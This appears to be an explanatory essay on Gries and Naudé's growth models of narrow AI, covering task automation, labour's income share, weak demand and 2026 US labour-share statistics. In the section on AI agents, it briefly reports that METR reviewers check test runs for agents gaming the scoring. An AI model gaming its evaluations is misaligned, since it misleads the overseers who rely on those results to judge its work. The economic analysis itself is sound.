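# Economic growth when AI is narrow machine learning: weak demand, inequality and the case against explosive growth

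## The claim and the growth theory behind it

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the value of the goods and services that an economy produces. Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect it by changing how much people and machines can make and who earns the income. Economists disagree widely about the size of the effect. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes the two ends of the debate. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, while others find it plausible that world output will eventually grow by more than 30% a year.

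The economists Wim Naudé, Thomas Gries and Nicola Dimitri are near the low end of growth forecasts, for a reason that is rare in growth theory. *Artificial Intelligence, Growth, and Inequality* (2024), a chapter of their book on the economics of AI, argues that explosive growth is unlikely because AI is narrow and because its spread can leave an economy with too little demand. They predict slow growth, rising inequality and nearly full employment, which they think already describes Western economies rather well. To account for both points, the book, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes that growth models treat AI as a supply of abilities that complement or replace labour, and let demand limit growth.

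Gries and Naudé developed the chapter's model in three earlier working papers. *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity* (2018) added AI to a growth model as a service that can substitute for labour, and allowed weak demand to hold the economy back. *Artificial Intelligence, Income Distribution and Economic Growth* (2020) divided work into tasks that firms may or may not automate. *The Race of Man and Machine* (2021) kept the tasks and described AI in more detail, as abilities that specialists put to use. The three papers share one mechanism, but their results differ on whether AI ultimately raises or lowers the growth rate.

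### Narrow AI, general AI and explosive growth

Narrow AI, which the 2024 chapter also calls specific AI, supplies particular abilities for particular tasks, such as translating a text, and needs people for the rest of the work. The term refers here to machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In the 2021 paper, Gries and Naudé distinguish abilities, which such software can have, from skills, which depend on experience and which they attribute only to people. An algorithm in their model therefore produces nothing until specialists apply it. In the book's preceding chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in the Production Function* (2024), they object more broadly that economists usually reduce AI to an assumption about how easily machines replace labour and ignore its narrow focus.

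General AI could do essentially all the work that people do, including research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a survey of growth models, defines it similarly as the ability to perform every cognitive task at least as well as skilled humans. With such a system, a company could manufacture labour. Naudé dismissed that prospect as "still only science fiction" in *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, an article on the OECD's website for AI policy. Trammell and Korinek, by contrast, start from the expectation that recent advances may lead to systems that can automate essentially all work.

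The 2024 claim depends on the premise that AI will remain narrow. A model of narrow AI assumes this, so it can show only that narrow AI will not bring explosive growth. *An Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Gries, Naudé and Dimitri, 2024), a short essay about the book, is more open on the point and counts both the arrival of general AI and the possibility of explosive growth among the questions that economists have neglected.

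Explosive growth means growth about ten times as fast as today's. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as world output, after inflation, exceeding 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Using the highest earlier level excludes cases where the world economy is only recovering from a disaster. The paper takes its threshold from the researcher Tom Davidson, who in 2021 defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. An economy growing by 30% a year doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

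### How new products make an economy grow

A production function is a formula for the output an economy gets from its inputs, such as workers, machines and knowledge. Productivity is output per unit of input, and labour productivity is output per worker or per hour of work. Potential output is what the economy would produce if it used all its available inputs productively. Most growth theory is about why potential output keeps rising.

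More machines cannot explain growth for long. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that earned Romer a Nobel prize, recalls Robert Solow's 1956 result that, with a given number of workers, each further machine adds less to output. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, attributed lasting growth to designs for new goods. A firm pays for a design once and can then use it in any number of factories at no extra cost. Jones gives the example that one more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet could do so for any number of workers. Firms pay for designs because they can sell a new good for more than it costs to make.

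Gries and Naudé build on Romer. In their model, firms that make final goods combine two kinds of input. One is human services, *H*, the joint contribution of ordinary labour and AI. The other is a range of intermediate products, which might be components or software packages. If there are *N* such products and firms use a quantity *x* of each, final output *Q* is

Q = N × H^(1−α) × x^α

where α, a number between zero and one, sets how strongly output responds to the quantity of each product.

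If α is one half, *H* is 100 and there are ten products with 25 units of each, then each product contributes the square root of 100 times the square root of 25, which is 50, and output is 500. If the economy then makes four times as many intermediate goods by making 100 units of each of the same ten products, output only doubles, to 1,000. If it instead makes 25 units of each of forty products, output quadruples, to 2,000. Returns diminish when the economy makes more of each product but not when it adds new ones, so in the long run income in the model grows as fast as the number of different products.

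Inventions arrive at a fixed rate from outside the model, but an invention adds to output only when it finds buyers. More inventions find buyers when firms purchase more intermediate goods, so growth depends on demand. Gries and Naudé call such growth semi-endogenous because the economy determines how many inventions reach the market but not how much people invent. Elsewhere the term usually refers to models in which long-run growth depends on population growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu use it in that sense.

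### Who earns the income

In these papers, the division of national income determines whether purchases keep pace with production. The labour share is the part that goes to ordinary workers, and the rest goes to the specialists who provide AI and the investors who finance new products. Official statistics usually count a software engineer's salary as labour income, so the labour share in the model is narrower than the published one.

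AI's effect on the labour share depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when the inputs' relative price changes by one percent. Suppose automated tasks become 10% cheaper relative to tasks that workers do. If σ is 2, firms raise their relative use of automated tasks by roughly 20%, and those tasks take a larger share of total spending even though each costs less. If σ is 0.5, relative use rises by only about 5%, and the automated share of spending shrinks. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one.

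Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between labour and capital as a whole (the stock of machines, buildings and equipment) at one or less. In the 2018 paper, however, σ measures how easily AI can replace labour, and in the 2020 and 2021 papers it measures how easily one task can replace another. Trammell and Korinek's estimate does not settle either value, because both could be well above one even if capital in general remained a complement to labour.

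### Why standard growth models have no lasting shortage of demand

Say's law, named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, is the assumption that production creates enough income and spending to buy everything produced. The income follows from bookkeeping, since whatever a buyer pays for a product becomes somebody's wage, profit or interest. But spending may fall short, because people can hold on to what they earn.

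Standard growth models rule this out in two steps. First, a representative household, a single imaginary household that stands for everyone, divides its income between present and future consumption. It follows the Euler equation, under which consumption grows faster the further the interest rate exceeds the household's impatience. Second, firms borrow and invest whatever the household saves. If the household earns 100 and consumes 80, firms invest the other 20; if it consumes 70, they invest 30. Total spending is 100 either way, so saving more changes what the economy makes and how fast it grows, but never leaves goods unsold. In the mainstream view, as Gries and Naudé describe it in the 2021 paper, recessions are temporary departures from a path of potential output to which the economy returns.

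A single representative household also cannot become more unequal. This is Gries and Naudé's main objection in the 2020 paper, because the device leaves out the different saving habits of rich and poor, which a study of automation needs. If AI moves a thousand dollars from a worker who would have spent it to an investor who will not, the representative household is as rich as before and its consumption does not change.

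Gries and Naudé therefore model each group's behaviour separately. Only workers consume, and they spend all their wages. Gries and Naudé also remove the link between saving and investment, and instead assume that firms invest in proportion to the new products that enter the market.

The argument needs both changes. If investors' savings still flowed automatically into new ventures, a lower labour share would shift spending from consumer goods to investment without changing the total. A critic can therefore accept everything the papers claim about inequality and still deny that demand must fall short. Even economists who accept the link can disagree about the outcome. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) also argue that automation lowers the labour share, which may cause a slump, but in their model a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by stimulating spending.

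### The puzzle of the 2010s

Gries and Naudé developed the model to explain a mismatch between forecasts and events. In a much-quoted study, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that automation could take over up to 47% of American jobs within ten to twenty years. Other economists had expected AI to speed up growth sharply. By 2018 AI had advanced quickly, yet unemployment in many rich countries was at historic lows, wages and productivity were growing slowly, and inequality was rising.

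For the United States, Gries and Naudé gave these average rates of labour productivity growth in the 2018 paper:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1950s | 2.3% |
| 1960s | 2.5% |
| 1970s | 1.03% |
| 1980s | 1.8% |
| 1990s | 2.5% |
| 2000s | 1.8% |
| 2010 to about 2018 | 1.8% |

They described the latest American rate as historically low, but in their own figures it equals the rates of the 1980s and 2000s and is well above that of the 1970s. The European figures are more striking. Since 2010, productivity had grown by 0.43% a year in the United Kingdom, 0.44% in Germany and 0.54% in France, and the British ten-year average was the lowest since the late eighteenth century. Growth in total output had also slowed. Drawing on the economist Robert Gordon, they reported American growth of 3.7% a year from 1920 to 1970, 3.1% from 1970 to 2006 and 1.35% in the decade after 2006. That last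 decade includes the 2008 financial crisis, which depressed demand for reasons unrelated to AI.

The 2018 paper reviews several other explanations from economists. Gordon thought that the computer revolution had matured and that new inventions mattered less. Others blamed statistics that miss the value of free digital services, or expected the gains to arrive once firms had learned to use the new tools. Gries and Naudé wrote that AI had spread too little to raise productivity and had probably not caused the rise in inequality up to then. For Germany, they thought weaker unions and cuts in social security were more likely causes. But if firms had hardly adopted AI by 2018, it could not yet have taken much income from workers, so the 2010s are at best weak evidence for their model, in which AI holds back demand.

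The 2020 and 2021 papers nevertheless present high employment alongside stagnant wages, productivity and output as the pattern the model can explain. In the model, AI takes over tasks, labour's share of income falls, consumption lags behind what the economy could produce, and growth stays below its potential. People keep their jobs because wages adjust instead of employment.

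## How narrow AI takes over tasks in the model

The link from AI to inequality and weak demand begins when firms choose who does each task. Labour economists define a task as a unit of work that produces some output, such as translating a page or checking an invoice. Most jobs consist of many tasks. The 2021 paper, which Gries and Naudé later included in their 2024 book, gives the fullest account of how AI takes over tasks.

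### The cost rule

Human services, *H*, come from a fixed range of tasks, which Gries and Naudé treat as points on a line of length one. No new tasks join the range. If *h(z)* is the output of task *z*, then

H = ( ∫ h(z)^((σ−1)/σ) dz )^(σ/(σ−1))

The integral adds up all the tasks on the line. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how well more output from one task makes up for less from another. Suppose half of the tasks produce 400 units each and the other half produce 100 each. If σ is 2, *H* is 225, and it would still be 100 if the weaker half produced nothing. If σ is 0.5, *H* is 160, and it would be zero in that case.

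Ordinary workers can do every task, and specialists who run AI can do some of them. An hour of ordinary work produces A_L × γ_L(z) units of task *z*, where A_L is general knowledge that anyone can use and γ_L(z) is how productive workers are at that task. An hour of a specialist's work produces A_IT × γ_IT(z) units, where A_IT is the number or quality of the available algorithms and γ_IT(z) is the specialist's expertise in applying them to the task.

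Within a single task the two methods are perfect substitutes, so a firm has no reason to mix them and picks the cheaper one. It gives the task to specialists if

w_IT / (A_IT × γ_IT(z)) < w_L / (A_L × γ_L(z))

where w_IT and w_L are the hourly wages of specialists and ordinary workers. Each side is the cost of one unit.

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and makes 10 units in that time, so each unit costs $3. A specialist with AI costs $90 an hour. In one task the specialist makes 100 units an hour, so each unit costs 90 cents and the firm automates. In another task the specialist makes 20 units an hour, twice the worker's output, but each unit costs $4.50, so the worker keeps the task. Since a specialist's hour costs three times as much as a worker's, firms automate only where AI makes the specialist more than three times as productive as the worker.

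Gries and Naudé order the tasks by AI's advantage over workers, from greatest to least. The cost rule then sets a single cutoff. Specialists with AI do all the tasks before it, and ordinary workers do the rest.

### What moves the cutoff

Suppose AI becomes twice as good. The specialist now makes 40 units an hour of the second task, and at a wage of $90 each unit costs $2.25. The firm would automate that task too. But wages do not stay put, because in the model everyone has work and wages adjust until firms want to employ them all. Allowing for this, the cutoff lies at the task for which

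γ_L / γ_IT = (R × B_L / B_IT)^(1/σ)

The AI-to-labour ratio, *R*, is AI technology times the number of specialists, divided by general knowledge times the number of ordinary workers. B_L and B_IT sum up how productive each group is across the tasks it does.

More AI, more specialists and fewer ordinary workers each raise *R*, which leads firms to automate more tasks. Doubling the AI moves the cutoff exactly as far as doubling the number of specialists or halving the ordinary workforce. More general knowledge leads firms to automate fewer tasks, because it makes ordinary workers more productive.

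The wage response can change whether firms automate a particular task. If σ is 2, doubling *R* multiplies the right-hand side of the formula by about 1.41 as long as each group keeps its old tasks. Firms would then automate tasks in which a specialist had originally been at least 2.1 times as productive as a worker, whereas before the threshold was three. The second task, with its factor of two, would still go to workers. Better AI has raised the specialist's pay to about $127 an hour for every $30 that a worker earns, so even at 40 units an hour each unit costs $3.18, compared with $3 for a worker. The actual shift is even smaller, because each newly automated task lowers B_L and raises B_IT.

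Gries and Naudé explain the result differently. They write that abundant algorithms raise ordinary workers' wages relative to specialists' wages, which encourages automation. Their wage formula implies this when the number of specialists rises, but not when algorithms improve and σ is above one. In that case ordinary workers become cheaper relative to specialists, and automation advances only because AI's productivity rises by more than specialists' pay.

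The slip matters for one proposed extension. In *Modelling artificial intelligence in economics* (2022), a journal article that sets out the task model on its own, Gries and Naudé suggest letting people change occupation. They expect higher wages for ordinary work to draw AI specialists back into it and slow automation. If σ is above one, better algorithms would instead lead more people to train as specialists, *R* would rise again and firms would automate further.

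Moving the cutoff adds almost nothing to output by itself, because both methods cost the same for a task at the cutoff. The gain comes from the tasks that AI already does, which become cheaper. For small improvements, the algebra of the 2021 paper implies that 1% more AI raises human services by 1% times the specialists' share of the income that human services earn. If specialists receive a fifth of that income, human services grow by 0.2%.

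### Abilities and skills

Gries and Naudé take their distinction between AI's abilities and people's skills from a 2020 European Commission working paper by Tolan and colleagues. In *Modelling artificial intelligence in economics* they illustrate it with recognising objects by sight. A program may have this ability, which people can apply to driving a car or identifying faces. It takes human skill to choose the use and fit the program to it.

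Any number of firms can run the same program at once, but a specialist can work on only one task at a time, so specialists' hours are the scarce input. This is why AI multiplies human time in the specialist's formula, and why A_IT is the same for every task.

The 2022 article also multiplies the algorithms by a term for data, because machine learning needs examples to learn from. Doubling the data would have the same effect as doubling the AI, although the article drops the term from its later formulas. Robots also have abilities, such as strength and endurance, but the article argues that AI depends more on data and on people with computing skills than robots do.

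The model uses a single number to cover sight, language and all other abilities. Relabelling that number "machine quality" would leave every result the same, so the idea of abilities changes the interpretation of the model more than its algebra. The results depend more on the assumption that AI needs specialists in proportion to what it produces.

### How the model differs from earlier ones

The 2018 paper had neither tasks nor specialists. Gries and Naudé combined labour *L* and AI *A* directly:

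H = (β × L^(−ρ) + (1−β) × A^(−ρ))^(−1/ρ)

β sets the weight of labour, and ρ determines how easily AI replaces it, with σ equal to 1/(1+ρ). AI in this version can replace both high-skilled and low-skilled workers. The AI's provider earns an income, but the formula does not include anyone who runs the AI.

The 2021 model gives a similar formula for total human services, but the weights on labour and AI, which were fixed in the 2018 model, now depend on the cutoff. Better AI therefore both improves the tasks that specialists already do and takes further tasks from ordinary workers. Because of the second effect, automation can reduce labour's share of income even in some cases where the 2018 formula implies that the share would rise.

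The range of tasks comes from the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their 2016 paper, *The Race Between Machine and Man*, models two kinds of innovation, one that lets machines do existing tasks and one that creates new tasks for people. The two can balance because automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which makes further automation less attractive and new tasks for people more attractive. But if machines become cheap enough relative to wages, they end up doing every task.

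In Gries and Naudé's model, specialists working with AI take the place that machines have in Acemoglu and Restrepo's. Firms can buy more machines, but the number of specialists is fixed. Gries and Naudé also leave out new tasks, which is curious because they criticise Acemoglu and Restrepo for overlooking that the creation of new tasks depends on demand, and therefore on who earns the income. Their own model constrains demand, but this cannot slow the creation of new tasks because there are none. New products still appear, but they do not give ordinary workers a wider range of tasks.

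### Whether some tasks stay human

Three assumptions make AI narrow in the 2021 model: ordinary workers keep some of the tasks, AI always needs specialists, and AI never invents anything.

The share of work that AI can do has grown quickly since 2021. Some of the best evidence concerns AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out a long series of steps on their own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert would take to do it.

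Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author had predicted about 24 hours for the end of the year. In May 2026 METR added an early version of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tests cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

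Individual estimates are rough at this length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The trend is much more certain. The time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and by late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer.

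These results do not show that AI can do whole jobs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and working toward results that no program can score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The human times also come from people new to the project, who take longer than experienced employees.

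AI's performance varies even among software tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This fits the model's assumption that AI's advantage varies from task to task.

Under the cost rule, whether a firm automates a task may depend on whether software can check the work. In the earlier example, the specialist has to make more than 30 usable units an hour to undercut the worker. If software can test the output, the specialist may well make 100. If someone has to read and judge every unit, the same AI may make only 20, and the firm will keep the worker. A model can therefore be very capable at open-ended work and still cost more per usable unit than the worker.

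The evidence so far supports the existence of a cutoff but gives no reason to expect it to stay where it is. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels.

In the model, some tasks stay human mainly because people do them more cheaply, rather than because AI can't do them. Gries and Naudé introduce a group of tasks that only people can perform, but they use the same symbol for the last task that AI is able to do and the last one that it does more cheaply. Their solution to the model depends only on cost. Because wages are flexible, ordinary workers always have something to do. For example, if AI improved so much that a unit of the second task cost 9 cents, a worker who makes 10 units an hour could keep the task by accepting less than 90 cents an hour.

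Ordinary workers would drop out of production only if they refused such wages or a minimum wage ruled them out. B_L would then be zero, and human services would reduce to

H = B_IT^(1/(σ−1)) × A_IT × L_IT

Once every task is automated, B_IT no longer changes, so twice as much AI would produce twice as many human services. This is a much stronger response than in the earlier example, where 1% more AI produced 0.2% more human services. If AI could not do some tasks at any price, the cutoff would stop at the first of them, and those tasks could eventually limit total output.

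### Whether AI needs specialists

The assumption that AI always needs specialists has held up less well. *Modelling artificial intelligence in economics* bases this assumption on the observation that no algorithm yet decided for itself where and how to apply its abilities. In 2022 a firm that wanted to automate a task typically needed experts to choose a method, gather data and train a program for that one purpose. The leading models of 2026 are general-purpose. The same model can translate a contract, write software and summarise a meeting, and people direct it in ordinary language.

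AI agents can now attempt tasks without anyone first breaking the problem down for them. In its tests, METR generally gives agents the same instructions and tools as the human professionals it pays to attempt the tasks, and the agents decide which steps to take.

People still do a good deal of work to set up the agent and check its results. METR's staff connect each new model to its tools, adjust the set-up on a small group of trial tasks and fix whatever breaks. Several reviewers then examine suspicious runs for signs that the agent has gamed the scoring. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks for about a thousand runs. METR has to be more careful than many firms would be, but a firm that relies on an agent's work also has to do some of this set-up and checking.

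In the model, doubling AI output takes twice as many specialist hours, but setting up an agent is closer to a fixed cost. Once the agent works, another thousand runs mainly need computing power and whatever checking the task requires. The model's assumption therefore holds best for open-ended work, where a person has to check every result.

Without it, the equations change in one of two ways, depending on what replaces the specialists. If computers do, computing power replaces specialist hours in the equations, and the price of computing replaces the specialist's wage. Suppose an hour of computing costs $10 and produces 20 units of the second task. Each unit then costs 50 cents, compared with $3 for the worker, so the firm automates a task it had left to people. *R* can grow as fast as firms build computers. The model is then close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's, including their case in which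 cheap machines eventually take over every task.

If ordinary workers run the AI themselves, the result is nearly the reverse. A worker on $30 an hour who uses AI to make 20 units of the second task per hour produces each for $1.50, half the previous cost, and keeps the task. AI then multiplies the output of the workers it replaces in the 2021 model, and they, rather than a separate group of specialists, receive the pay for AI-assisted work. The more realistic version probably depends on the use. Agents that work unattended for hours are closer to the 2021 model, while an office worker who drafts letters with a chatbot is closer to the version in which workers run the AI.

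The remaining assumption is that AI never invents, which the model represents by fixing the rate at which new ideas arrive. If AI could invent, that rate would rise with the amount of AI, which opens the usual route to explosive growth. Gries and Naudé consider only the opposite effect, that effort put into AI may leave less for inventing new products.

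## How automation changes labour's share of income

When specialists with AI take over a task, they also receive the income from it. Gries and Naudé express this in formulas that divide national income among ordinary workers, the specialists and owners who provide AI, and the financiers who pay to launch new products.

### The three income shares

Suppose an economy produces final output worth 900, and α, the exponent on intermediate products in the production function, is 1/3. With a function of this form, firms spend a fraction α of their output, here 300, on intermediate products and the remaining 600 on human services. Each maker of an intermediate product is a monopolist whose most profitable price is 1/α times its cost, or three times. So 100 of the 300 covers the cost of making the products, and 200 is profit, which goes to the financiers. Making the products uses up 100 of final output,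 so national income is 800, of which human services earn 75% and financiers 25%.

For any α, human services earn 1/(1+α) of national income. If *s* is the fraction of this that goes to ordinary workers, the shares are

| Group | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | s/(1+α) |
| AI specialists and owners | (1−s)/(1+α) |
| Financiers | α/(1+α) |

with

s = 1 / [1 + ((1−Γ)/Γ)^(1/σ) × R^((σ−1)/σ)]

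The expression after "1 +" is the specialists' income divided by the workers' income. It depends on how much AI the economy has relative to labour, *R*, and on how the two groups divide the tasks, which Γ measures. Γ is the workers' share of all tasks, weighted by productivity, B_L / (B_L + B_IT). Each task's weight is the productivity of the group that does it, raised to the power σ−1. If σ is 2, that power is one, and a Γ of 0.8 means the workers' productivities across their tasks add up to four times the specialists'.

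With these illustrative values and an *R* of 1, specialists earn half as much as workers, because the square root of 0.2/0.8 is 0.5. Workers receive two thirds of the 75%, or half of national income. The next table shows the effect of raising *R* while holding the task cutoff fixed.

| R | Ordinary workers | AI specialists and owners | Financiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 31% | 25% |
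| 4 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

In the model, the financiers' share depends only on α, so it does not change, and whatever share ordinary workers lose goes to the people who provide AI. Gries and Naudé write in the conclusion of their 2021 paper that AI can also raise the share of financial wealth owners, but this contradicts their formula.

### Why the elasticity of substitution matters

Doubling *R* with a fixed cutoff doubles the output of automated tasks relative to the output of workers' tasks. Buyers take the extra output only at a lower price. If σ is 2, the relative price has to fall by about 29%, so relative spending on automated tasks rises by about 41% and labour's share falls. Wages can still rise if total income grows fast enough.

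Now suppose σ is 0.5 and specialists again start with half as much income as workers. Buyers have little use for more automated output without more of everything else, so when *R* doubles, the relative price of automated output falls by three quarters and relative spending on it halves. Specialists end up with a quarter as much income as workers, and labour's share rises from 50% to 60%.

In the full model the cutoff moves too, and the income from each newly automated task shifts from workers to specialists. With σ above one, this adds to labour's loss. If Γ fell from 0.8 to 0.75 while *R* doubled, labour's share in the first example would drop to 41% instead of 44%. With σ below one, the two effects work in opposite directions, and labour's share in the second example ends up below 50% only if further automation raises (1−Γ)/Γ by more than about 41%.

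The effect on labour's share therefore depends on how AI's advantage over workers varies from task to task. If the next tasks suit AI almost as well as those firms have just automated, a small increase in AI leads firms to automate many more. If the advantage drops steeply, or AI cannot do the next task at all, firms automate hardly any more tasks and labour's share rises.

The algebra in the 2021 paper implies that labour's share falls whenever the overall elasticity is above one. This elasticity is the percentage change in the use of AI relative to labour when their relative cost changes by one percent and firms have had time to reassign tasks. It equals σ plus a positive term for the reassigned tasks, so it can be above one even when σ is not.

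Gries and Naudé describe this result differently in their two papers. In the abstract of the 2020 paper, they wrote that automation can reduce labour's share "no matter the size" of the elasticity, which is correct as a claim about what is possible. Later in the paper they wrote that it "will" do so, just after conceding that the share "will not necessarily increase" when the elasticity is below one. They reasoned that the effect of newly automated tasks is always negative, but this does not determine the sign of the total effect when the other effect is positive. In 2021 they wrote more carefully that automation will "likely" reduce the share even if the elasticity is low. The algebra does not support even "likely", because the paper has no data on how quickly AI's advantage declines from one task to the next.

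### Estimates of substitution between AI and labour

Recent models of AI mostly assume a value for this elasticity or borrow one from research on other kinds of capital. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies, calls the elasticity between AI and formal labour its pivotal parameter. It cites Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's 2021 empirical estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States, but notes that this estimate is for traditional capital.

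*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) tries values from 1.5 to 10 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI. The range is a test of the model's sensitivity, not an estimate. Every value is above one, so each would lower labour's share in the example with a fixed cutoff.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates the labour-substitution ratio, the share of a task's labour that AI can replace, for tasks that consist of sorting items into classes. With two classes, the ratio was 80.4% for a small system and 91.1% for a medium-sized one. The paper also calculates that, with 500 classes, 1% more training steps would raise the ratio by 0.54% for the small system but by only 0.11% for the medium one.

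These numbers describe AI's performance within a single task. In Gries and Naudé's model, they would help determine AI technology and the specialists' productivity, and therefore which tasks firms automate. σ measures how easily the output of one task can substitute for that of another. If a system replaced 91% of the labour in a task whose output is a poor substitute for anything else, σ would still be low.

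To estimate σ, economists would need to see AI become cheaper while firms kept the same division of tasks, and then compare spending on automated and human tasks. But firms reassign tasks as AI improves, so data on total spending would measure the overall elasticity instead. That would be more useful for predicting labour's share, since it includes both substitution between tasks and the reassignment of tasks. The clearest results of the 2020 and 2021 papers depend on σ being above one, an assumption that remains plausible but unproven until such estimates exist.

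### Labour shares in 2026

The labour share in the United States is at its lowest recorded level on two official measures. Workers in nonfarm businesses received 52.7% of output as compensation in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The series begins in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it peaked in 1960, and *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives the figures for 2000 and early 2026.

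| Quarter | US labour share, nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The other measure covers the whole economy. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The share for 2026 is on course to be the first annual figure below half since records began in 1929. It is lower than the BLS figure partly because it counts only employees' pay as labour income, while BLS also credits the self-employed with pay for their own work.

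Labour's share of income has fallen much less worldwide than in the United States. The UN's International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that workers received 52.4% of world income in 2024, down from 53.0% in 2014. AI could still be a cause of the American decline, since many of the largest AI companies are American and their profits count as American income.

Published labour shares include the pay of specialists who are employees, so they may not show the shift in Gries and Naudé's model. In the example, doubling *R* lowers the model's labour share from 50% to 44%, but the published share would stay at 75% because workers and specialists together still receive 75% of national income. The published share would fall only if the owners of AI took the gains as profit, and the formulas do not separate owners from specialists.

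US corporate profits rose quickly in 2026, by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7% in a year, while their labour cost per unit fell by 0.8%. If AI caused this, most of the rewards went to owners rather than to the specialists who run the AI.

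### Rival explanations for the American decline

Much of the fall in labour's share came too early for AI to explain it. The share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to decline in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr, reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. More than half of the decline since 2000 had therefore happened by the early 2010s, when few firms used machine learning.

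*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a New York Fed paper, compares the fall in labour's share of income since the pandemic with earlier periods. It finds that the share moves with the business cycle in a similar way, and that a similar proportion of the change comes from reallocation, the movement of activity between parts of the economy with different labour shares. That makes a sudden break due to generative AI less likely, although earlier automation could be part of the older trend.

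Economists have proposed several causes that do not require AI:

- **Market power.** A firm with few competitors can raise its prices further above its costs, so profits grow relative to pay. A paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), considers this alongside technology. Gries and Naudé's model cannot, because its monopolists always charge 1/α times their costs.
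- **Bargaining.** Phillips reports that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly in the past five years. In the model people earn what their work adds to output, so bargaining has no role.
- **Interest rates.** The New York Fed's *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026) links the labour share to the natural rate of interest, roughly the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Both have fallen over the past 25 years, and in its model the structural changes that move one also move the other.
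- **Tax accounting.** Many doctors, lawyers and financiers own the firms they work in and can take their earnings as profit instead of salary. The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the decline in the corporate labour share since 2000 to such reclassification, according to the newsletter econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*

Unlike the others, the last explanation involves no loss to workers. If Zidar and Zwick are right, about a third of the decline comes from people changing how they report the same kind of income.

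The most recent figures are consistent with technology reducing labour's share. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly pay after inflation by 0.7%, according to the BLS. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) describes a productivity boom in which output is growing faster than wages. But labour's share falls whenever pay lags behind productivity and prices, whatever the reason, so the gap doesn't show that AI is the cause.

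The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) found that surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey were using AI to change how work is done rather than to reduce employment. This is consistent with Gries and Naudé's model, in which workers keep their jobs while their share of income falls. It also suggests that job losses would be a poor way to detect that mechanism. A better test would compare the labour share in firms or industries that adopted AI early with the share in otherwise similar ones that did not.

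### Wage and wealth inequality

Wage inequality means differences in pay among workers, and wealth inequality means differences in what people own. Neither has to rise or fall with the labour share.

In this example, labour's share falls to 44% when *R* doubles, but wage inequality can rise or fall. If *R* doubles because AI becomes twice as good, the number of people in each group stays the same and a specialist's pay rises by 41% relative to a worker's. Official statistics would record this as higher wage inequality if the specialists are employees. If *R* doubles because there are twice as many specialists, more people divide the specialists' income, so each specialist's pay falls by about 29% relative to a worker's and the wage gap narrows.

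In the model, training more specialists would therefore reduce one kind of inequality but lower ordinary workers' share of income. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) also finds that better AI raises one group's wages relative to another's, but only during the "substitution phase". Both results are theoretical.

A lower labour share makes households more unequal to the extent that a minority owns most of the capital. If every household owned the same amount of stock, higher profits would make up for lower wages on average. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*, reports Goldman Sachs's view that most Americans own too little capital to benefit.

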